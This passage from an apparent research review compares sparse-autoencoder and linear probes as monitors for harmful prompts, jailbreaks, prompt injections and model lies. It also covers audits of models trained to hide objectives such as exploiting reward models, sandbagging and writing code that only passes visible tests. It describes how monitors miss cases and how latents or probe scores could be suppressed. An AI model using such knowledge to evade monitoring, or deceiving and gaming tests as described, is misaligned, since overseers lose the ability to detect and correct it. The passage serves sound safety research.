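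In defense of SAE probes, 8.7% isn't zero, and Tillman and Mossing used a more capable model and an SAE that they had trained further on conversations, though not on data for these particular tasks. But they didn't test a linear probe that learns which tokens to use, so their results show only that an SAE probe that uses the whole passage often beats a linear probe that uses one token, not that SAE latents are better than raw activations. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that pooling across tokens might improve both kinds of classifier.

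Another of Tillman and Mossing's methods held up better than the SAE probe. They added a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. In all four shifted cases, this matched or beat the ordinary linear probe. It takes extra computation, because the model must process the passage again in a new format, but it needs no SAE. The fixed text that David and colleagues added to reduce the damage from typos worked in a similar way, by giving the model more tokens at which to combine information about the message.

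Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on the SAE's pre-activations. These did about as well as probes on the latents, so the benefit of the SAE probe doesn't seem to depend on latents switching on and off. A monitor that uses pre-activations would avoid sudden jumps in score at the thresholds, though an attacker could still shift its score gradually.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Most tests of unfamiliar data change one thing, such as the language. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead collected 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and tested each dataset with a probe trained only on the others. Two datasets used the same setup and counted as one, so there were 17 rounds. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and "prompt injections", which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for someone else, such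 as an email.

The standard way to test a probe is to hold out some prompts from every dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in this test, but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in the standard test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

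An SAE probe did even worse on a new dataset, with an AUROC of 0.838. The linear probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, because no trained SAE was available for a later layer. The difference in layers doesn't explain the gap, because a linear probe at layer 27 classified 82.3% of the prompts correctly, compared with 74.5% for the SAE probe.

Results on individual datasets vary a lot around the average. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified correctly in eight of the 17 rounds. The linear probe is at layer 31.

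| Held-out dataset | Content | Linear probe (%) | SAE probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 26.1 |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4 | 58.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6 | 80.7 |
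| Jayavibhav | Malicious and harmless prompts in equal shares | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 82.6 | 85.7 |

The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets, often by a small margin. BIPIA, the largest dataset at 15,000 prompts, alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference in average accuracy. The two probes were fairly close on plain harmful requests, which are the main thing a bioweapons monitor has to catch. But the datasets on which the SAE probe fell far behind consisted almost entirely of attacks, so its extra errors there were mostly missed attacks.

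Which probe did better also depended on the model. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was right on 76.2% of the prompts and the linear probe on 68.3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe led by less than two points at the same layer. However, on a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, the SAE probe caught every attack and the linear probe caught only 28.7%. Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations is a tendency of the Llama models, not a general rule. These reversals are the best current evidence for SAE probes on unfamiliar data, but a developer couldn't have predicted them from tests on familiar data.

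Smith and colleagues' 0.999 may partly reflect similarity between their training and test data. They trained on HarmBench and tested partly on AdvBench, and Fomin found that these two datasets lie close together in Llama's activations. When Fomin held out both at once, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Although Smith and colleagues used a different model and added unseen jailbreaks, the underlying harmful requests may not have been very unfamiliar.

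To find out what the SAE probes had learned, Fomin measured how much each latent's weight depended on any one dataset. If a latent has the weight w_j when the probe trains on everything and w_j^(−i) when it trains without dataset i, its retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A latent that keeps its full weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention of about 1. One latent kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention of 0.5 or less on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. With other reasonable cutoffs, the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56%.

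Fomin's further tests don't support the conclusion that these latents caused the failures on new data. Removing the 14 suspect latents on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other latents carried much of the same information. Removing the 22 on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The SAE probe also did better than the linear probe on Gemma, the model with the larger share of suspect latents. Raw activations contain accidental cues too. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 86.4% of the time from activations at layer 27, and 96.6% from the SAE latents at that layer.

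Fomin cautions that these results don't measure robustness to an attacker who adapts. They do show that a developer could see a nearly perfect score on the standard test and then deploy a monitor that misses more than half of a new set of harmful requests.

### More latents, more labels and better training data

The studies also differ in how many latents a probe could use. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 or 128, Smith and colleagues used up to 50, Tillman and Mossing used 1,000, and Bricken and colleagues let the fitting procedure choose from all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that more latents generally helped, so a defender of SAE probes can argue that the negative studies allowed too few. But a larger set is harder to inspect, and raising the limit isn't enough by itself. Fomin fitted a probe to the full SAE output, and it still performed worse on Llama.

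Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe did best when labels were plentiful, while the linear probe with an added question did better when they were few. This counts against the original argument that latents would help most when labels were scarce. Max-pooling may be the reason, because it gives a probe many more active latents per prompt, and separating useful latents from coincidental ones then takes more examples.

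A third explanation is that the negative studies used SAEs trained on the wrong text. The public SAEs that Smith and colleagues started from had been trained on web text formatted as user messages, but not on real conversations with the model. When they trained these SAEs further on conversations, the best single latents improved a good deal, and about half of the gap to the linear probe closed. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch did no better, and neither did including the harmful prompts from the probe's training set. SAE training data therefore accounts for part of the disagreement, and defenders can reasonably expect better SAEs to narrow the gap further. But an SAE trained mostly on biology text, like the one in the translation test, is an option only for a developer who knows beforehand which danger to watch for.

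Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected more broadly in a comment on Smith and colleagues' post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that the case for expecting this had been weak from the start. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the kind of thing people need to detect, so if linear probes detect it and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The team member would have accepted slightly worse performance but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

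Marks seems right that poor results from a sparse probe don't prove an SAE's concepts wrong. But the reply is more relevant to someone choosing a monitor, because a monitor has to work with existing SAEs.

Marks also described an experiment he would consider fair, in which people use their understanding of a task to decide which latents a classifier may use. A few experiments come close to this, with modest results. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to a task, then removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and didn't help on a third, and the gains were small compared with the losses from the shift. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last, whose description was about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French text. When Bricken and colleagues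 removed the academic-formatting latent and retrained their classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets, where the cue still worked, and no better on the "human" one.

All of these comparisons depend on labelled examples. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect data that separates the unwanted behaviour from everything else. Without such data, a linear probe can't be trained, but an alarm can still be set on a single latent. Labels for harmful requests are easy to get, however, and single latents were the weakest monitors that Smith and colleagues tried.

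## Detecting lies and deception

Lies are much harder to label than harmful requests. The text alone shows that a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but whether an answer is a lie also depends on what the model believes. If a model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may be lying or simply wrong.

### What counts as a lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lies told by open models, counts an answer as a lie if the model believes it is false. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from its answers in other settings. For example, if a model answers a biosecurity question correctly in a neutral context but incorrectly in a threatening one, they label the incorrect answer a lie.

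Each label therefore requires at least two measurements, and the model has to be consistent enough for the comparison to be meaningful. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarded the questions it got wrong.

An easier method is to instruct the model to lie and label everything it then writes as deceptive, but this mislabels many answers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 models and found that 29–41% of the "deceptive" answers were probably not lies, because the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. Using another model as a judge leaves some responses without a clear label. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort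 1,995 responses into honest, deceptive and ambiguous, and had to drop the 766 ambiguous ones.

Role-play is a harder case. A model playing a flat-earther is doing what the user asked when it says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues still count this as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant and exposes users to the same false claim. A model can also mislead someone without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) shows that some models do this reliably, and that probes trained on true and false statements detect this kind of deception much less well than they detect lies.

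### How far linear probes transfer

The usual reference point for linear probes is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One of its probes was trained on statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Kumar gives the headline result as an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B.

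Later tests have produced much worse results. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt both probes on the same model and tested them on questions that the model had answered twice, once as an assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts. Both probes did fairly well when each answer appeared after the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup, a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt without detecting the falsehood. To rule this out, they placed both answers after the character's prompt.

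They also built a test in which the correct answer always breaks an instruction. For example, the model has to put its answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
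|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.170 means that the probe usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. It had apparently learned to treat disobedience as dishonesty, perhaps because the two go together in models trained to be honest. The researchers' own probe avoided this because its training data included instructions to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 is good evidence that better training data helps, since it was not trained on any such characters.

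Kumar reports a similar improvement, though most of it came from probing a different layer. Probes trained on Gemma 3 27B were nearly perfect on ordinary answers, but their average AUROC fell to 0.485 when the model had to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a child. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983. However, this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921.

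Kumar also found that a probe separated honest answers from "deceptive" ones equally well whether or not the model had obeyed the instruction to lie. So the probe was detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention that the model failed to carry out. Instructed lies are therefore a doubtful substitute for lies that a model tells unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. The detector was almost perfect on instructed deception but barely detected spontaneous deception. Its overall score was still high because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous.

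A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at a practical cutoff. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Google's Gemini. It could therefore detect signs of falsification in the transcripts, but not information present only in Gemini's own activations.

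### The same probes on activations and on latents

The most direct comparison of linear probes with SAE probes on lies comes from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They used Gemma 2 27B and a public SAE with 131,072 latents, about two thirds of the way through the model. They trained each kind of probe twice, once on the activations and once on the latents, using 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of assistants that fabricate, omit or exaggerate facts. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from *Liars' Bench*:

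- In the convincing game, the model has instructions to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, developers have trained the model to know the user's gender and keep it secret, and the model denies knowing it.
- In the harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity because the context is harmful.
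- In the harm-pressure knowledge report, the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, although it does know.

The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary linear probe (logistic regression) and for what Moustafa and colleagues call an upper bound. For the upper bound, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on the activation at the end. They trained it on half the examples of one kind of lie and tested it on the other half.

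| Kind of lie | Activations | Latents | Upper bound, activations | Upper bound, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that latents and raw activations perform similarly. The scores are similar, but they give little evidence about which would make a better monitor. Both probes scored at or near chance on the gender secret and the harm-pressure choice, so those results would look much the same whether the SAE had kept all the information about lying or discarded it all. The two probes tied on the convincing game, the only one of the four tasks on which both did clearly better than chance.

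The upper-bound probes show that the failures weren't due to a lack of signal, at least for three of the four kinds of lie. These probes were trained on the same kind of lie as in the test, and they read the model's state after a question about deception. The training data made most of the difference. Another of Moustafa and colleagues' probes read the same position but was trained on DolusChat, and on activations it scored only 0.48 on the convincing game and 0.43 on the knowledge report, compared with 0.92 and 0.79 for the upper bound.

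Accidental cues that run through a whole dataset can also inflate the upper bound, as they can inflate scores on the standard test in Fomin's study, so a score of 0.92 doesn't prove that the activations contain a general signal of lying. For the harm-pressure choice, even this favourable set-up reached only 0.61, so comparing monitors on that dataset is close to worthless.

On the three kinds of lie with a clear signal, the SAE seems to have kept nearly all of it, since the two upper bounds differ by at most 0.03. These bounds only measure performance on familiar data, however, so this may not be a better result than the one for harmful intent. In that case, the SAE also seemed to do no damage on familiar data, but it had discarded information that mattered on new data.

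The scores for the knowledge report are below chance, so both probes tended to give the lies higher honesty scores than the truth. Reversing the probes' outputs would give AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to do so. The effect was stronger in another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where a linear probe at a similar depth scored 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

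Work by von Klinski and colleagues suggests another explanation. A probe they trained on DolusChat scored 0.032 on the test where the true answer breaks an instruction, so it almost always treated disobedience as lying. Safety training teaches models not to offer hazardous knowledge, so a probe that confuses disobedience with dishonesty might classify an honest admission of that knowledge as a lie and a false denial as honest. Nobody has tested this explanation on the knowledge report, and von Klinski and colleagues used a different model.

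These denials are also the lies that a monitor inside the model would be most useful for catching. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a language model judging the transcript did best overall on *Liars' Bench* but couldn't detect these denials, because a reader can't tell from "I don't know how to do that" whether the model knows.

Probes with similar AUROCs can also miss different numbers of lies. With the cutoff at 0.5, the linear probe missed 7% of the lies in the convincing game and the SAE probe missed 14%, despite equal AUROCs. For the knowledge report, the figures were 68% and 87%. Moustafa and colleagues didn't report false alarms at this cutoff, so the SAE probe may have flagged fewer honest answers too. They also didn't test whether chance could explain any of the differences.

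Moustafa and colleagues used a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations as training data when they compared activations with latents. Different training data might have made the comparison more informative. In a separate experiment with linear probes, they trained on the three kinds of lie separately as well as together, and the full mixture was not the best choice for any of them.

### Features labelled as deception

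A single-feature alarm needs no labelled lies for training. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features already labelled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" were active when a model lied. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. The model was given a transcript of five invented rounds and told that it was the secret leader of the minority team and would win if the other players elected it president. In the sixth round, it was asked directly which team it was on.

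This design makes labelling easy, because the prompt includes the model's true team. All 38 models tested lied at least once, but each had only 2 to 30 attempts, and the rate varied. Grok 3, for example, lied in 2 of 10. The models were also instructed to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so these are lies within a game, which some people wouldn't count as deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at the SAE features of a Gemma 2 model during these lies. Four features, labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", were inactive in most cases. They were also inactive on some transcripts in which an AI stockbroker hid its use of inside information from its managers. Only a feature about secrecy in interactions was reliably active on the lies.

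An alarm on any of the four would have missed most of these lies, but the researchers don't give counts or compare the lies with honest answers. That comparison matters most for the secrecy feature, which might be just as active when a player tells the truth, because the game is about secret roles. Pooling could create a similar problem for the other features. The game's rules discuss deception openly, so an alarm that used a deception feature's maximum activation over the entire prompt might go off before the model wrote anything.

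In a second experiment, they tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 features related to deception, secrecy and identity in another SAE. They could set each feature anywhere from fully suppressed to its maximum. With very few exceptions, the model kept lying about its team. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the answers much less coherent. Adjusting one feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise wouldn't.

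The failure to stop the lies is weaker evidence about monitoring than the inactive features are, because a latent can be a reliable sign of lying without causing it. Several latents may also carry the same information, in which case suppressing one changes little.

A latent that stays inactive on lies may have the wrong label or may be fragile, and the remedies differ. If the label is wrong, the latent responds to something other than the concept in its description, and an alarm on it will miss lies however they are worded. A latent active on 5 of 100 lies and 5 of 100 honest answers has this problem, and the remedy is to choose another latent. A fragile latent is active on most lies, but a small change of wording can switch it off. For example, it might be active on 90 of the lies and 5 of the honest answers, but on only 20 of the same lies after an edit. Its label was reasonable, so the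 developer would need a sturdier SAE or a monitor that combines many latents.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' results suggest that the features were mislabeled. To show fragility, they would have needed a feature that was active on lies and an edit that turned it off, but most of their features were inactive from the start. This would be expected if the features represent knowledge about lies rather than the act of lying, as Templeton and colleagues cautioned.

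The same experiment can sometimes show that a feature is mislabelled and that it is easy to trigger falsely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Those features were evidently responding to certain words rather than to reasoning, and the same few words would be enough to cause false alarms. Nobody seems to have run this test on deception features.

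DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or refused. They then looked for the latents whose average values differed most between trades and refusals. In plots of the latents from two SAEs, the two groups formed fairly distinct clusters.

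This suggests that many latents together can carry information that individual labels miss, which is also the argument for SAE probes. But the groups were trades and refusals, not lies and honest answers. The labels of the most useful latents included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so those latents may just have detected whether a response contained a trade. The researchers judged the separation from heatmaps and two-dimensional maps, and didn't test a classifier on new responses.

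### Directions that transfer

Probes trained on some lies may fail to detect others because they rely on the wrong directions, even when the activations contain a signal of lying. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. They trained a linear probe on role-plays and tested it on the other three. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a simulated trader had to confirm that it hadn't used inside information, 0.706 on the trader's earlier reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on a task.

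They then broke the role-play activations down into principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They used a computer search to pick a small set of the first 100 components and retrained the probe on the role-plays using only that set. With about 15 components for the reports and 14 for sandbagging, the AUROC rose to around 0.93 and 0.83 respectively, almost as high as for a probe trained directly on those datasets.

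The search used labelled examples from the new dataset to choose the components, so a developer without such labels couldn't repeat it. But it shows that the role-plays contained enough information to train a much better probe. A probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original.

Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any labels from the new data. They had a language model describe each component from the passages with its highest and lowest values, then rate how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the trader's reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is close to the experiment Marks had proposed for SAEs, and it worked better here than Kantamneni and colleagues' attempts to prune latents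 by their descriptions.

The only part of the study that uses an SAE gives some reason to doubt that latents would do equally well. Yoo and Skapars compared each component's direction with the SAE's decoder directions and found that the match got steadily worse for later components, which they took as a reason to keep only the first 100. Yet when they ran the search on the complete datasets, more than half of the components it chose were beyond the 50th, whereas the 15 components that mattered most to the original probe were all among the first 41.

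The directions that transferred were therefore often ones that no single latent matches well. SAE training could produce this pattern because it penalizes reconstruction error, and misrepresenting a direction along which activations vary little adds little to that error. But a combination of latents could still represent such a direction, and Yoo and Skapars didn't train an SAE probe to test this. They also used only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

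### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests whether the features that a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. A linear probe for the truth of the statements had an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked an SAE's latents by |w·d_i|, which measures how strongly latent i's decoder direction moves the probe's score, and separately by a gradient-based estimate of how much each latent affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although this is far more than expected by chance.

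To test the rankings, the researchers removed 16 latents at a time from the activation and let the model answer.

| Latents removed | Answers that changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe's ranking | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

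The latents in the third row shifted the probe's score about three times as much as those in the second row, but changed half as many answers. Targeting latents like these might therefore lower the probe's score without changing the model's answers. A monitor that relied on what drives the answer would be harder to evade this way.

The first row weakens the contrast. The probe's ranking ignores how active each latent is, and a latent that is almost never active contributes nothing, however well it aligns with the probe. When the researchers accounted for activity, the latents that mattered most to the probe also had the largest effect on the answers. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe as a whole does read something the model uses.

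It's less clear that the latents that were high in both rankings represent deception. In a run with 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the model didn't become more honest. These latents seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that would be a lie.

The same study tested a probe for a different kind of dishonesty, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the margin by which this probe separated cheating from honest code, with the other 74% left in the reconstruction error. This explains why removing 50 latents flipped many of the code probe's classifications on the reconstruction but hardly any on the real activation. A monitor restricted to the SAE's latents would have lacked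 most of the information the linear probe used.

### The attacks that are missing

None of these four studies of SAEs and deception attacked a monitor by changing the text. Moustafa and colleagues and Yoo and Skapars tested unfamiliar kinds of lie, and *Decodability is Not Causality* edited activations directly. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave their game other themes, such as snails against slugs, but only to check that the models still lied. Kumar and von Klinski and colleagues changed the prompts much more aggressively, but they didn't search for the most damaging changes, and they tested only linear probes.

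We therefore don't know whether a working deception latent could be suppressed as easily as the latents that Li and colleagues attacked. To test this, researchers would first need a latent that is active on lies and inactive on honest answers to the same questions, and DeLeeuw and colleagues' secrecy feature is at best a candidate. Adding a word to a prompt leaves most harmful requests harmful, but it could easily make a model stop lying, in which case the latent should switch off. After every edit, the researchers would therefore have to establish again what the model believed and whether its answer contradicted that belief.

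The attacker might also be the model rather than the user. A user who wants help with a weapon chooses the words that the monitor sees, but a lying model writes many of those words itself. It could accidentally produce wording that keeps a latent inactive, or it could do so because training had rewarded answers that didn't trigger the monitor. A search over user prompts would cover only some of these cases.

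## Audits for hidden objectives and use in deployed systems

A deception latent that is active on only some lies could still be useful in an audit, where people or AI agents search a model for problems, because an active latent can suggest something to check. But a live monitor has to classify each text as it arrives, often without other evidence.

An unstable feature can still be useful in an audit, even if it makes a monitor miss many cases. Suppose a latent is active on a random 40% of the answers in which a model pursues a hidden objective. An alarm on that latent misses the other 60%. An auditor who reads the latent on ten such answers has a 99.4% chance of seeing it active at least once, and can then question the model further to test whether it has a hidden objective. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor has lost some time.

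An audit loses this tolerance if the model's training has suppressed the latent on all ten answers, since reading ten more won't help. Audits are also as vulnerable as monitors when auditors treat inactive latents as evidence that a model is safe, because the auditors then have no suspicion to test.

### A model trained to hide its objective

In 2025, Sam Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran an "auditing game", in which teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained it to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

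The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to get high scores from reward models, which score answers during training so that developers can reinforce the good ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how its makers trained it. They first used text that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford research paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To win the later versions of the game, the auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

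People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the game to AI agents that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour. The researchers call interpretability tools and training-data search key to winning.

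Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same text as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search those documents. A developer who has the documents can search them directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran their own version of the game with a newer agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE didn't reliably improve the agent's success rate, whatever other tools the agent had. The agent found features for single habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the bias of reward models. When the agent could search the first stage's training text, it did well without any interpretability tool, because it searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents that could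 search all the training data did worse. They mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because they assumed the problem came from there.

So the finding did not require an SAE, but the search was unusually easy because the makers had planted documents that described the objective in plain words. If a model developed a hidden objective by itself, its training data might contain nothing like that.

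Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main tool, a natural language autoencoder, did help in that harder situation. It uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without searching any training data, which suggests that the activations contained information about the objective that the SAE's latents didn't make visible. But the describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented paper and may have added some of that knowledge to its descriptions.

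A developer can also find latents by comparing known cases of concealment with confessions. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, did this with an open model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. After a correction for testing many latents at once, 43 differed between the two kinds of response. The difference reappeared in another release of the data when the author pooled the latents over the model's responses alone, but not over the whole conversation. An auditor can try both ways of pooling and follow up on whichever gives a lead, but a monitor's designer has to pick the right one beforehand. Some of the 43 latents also reflected ordinary patterns of wording that the deceptive training had amplified, so an alarm based on them might respond to phrasing more than to concealment.

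### SAEs against simpler auditing tools

A single game can't show which tools are useful in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

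An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time, partly because habits like flattery show up in normal conversation.

The best tools didn't read activations at all. They used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and they worked in different ways:

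- Text completion, in which the target continues raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the tool writes the first words of the target's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. They then had a language model discard the tokens whose latents had no common theme, since these were probably noise. This filtering is acceptable in an audit, but if a monitor did the same, attackers could try to evade it by making the latents on a harmful passage look incoherent.

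The SAE made a clear difference on one behaviour, the model's scepticism of AI regulation, which appeared only when it discussed particular laws. The table shows how often the agent found this behaviour in the version of the model that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
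| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 15 |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 15 |

After seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is the kind of help an audit needs, since no single feature had to identify the behaviour. But the two tools that used varied prompts were more reliable and needed no access to the model's activations.

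A useful feature may also fail to help the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The SAE tool listed a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good lead, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The low success rate with SAEs is therefore partly due to the agents. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might have learned more from the same latents.

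Tools that read or alter activations did worst on the models trained most strongly against confessing. For models trained on documents, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the training against confessing was weaker. When it was stronger, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 on those trained on conversations. The drop shows that results on cooperative models can be a poor guide to less cooperative ones. It doesn't show that models can learn to evade an SAE, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models to avoid confessing in words, not to keep any latent inactive.

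Researchers deliberately planted the behaviours in all of these models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when explaining a piece of code, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

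The researchers collected many such experiments and used them to test interpretability tools. They showed an agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. Each SAE call returned descriptions of the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens, so an agent could see up to 2,400 entries over five calls.

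None of the tools helped the agents do better than one that only read the transcript. This was true for both target models and for agents built on models from three companies. The researchers also had an AI agent adjust the prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help either.

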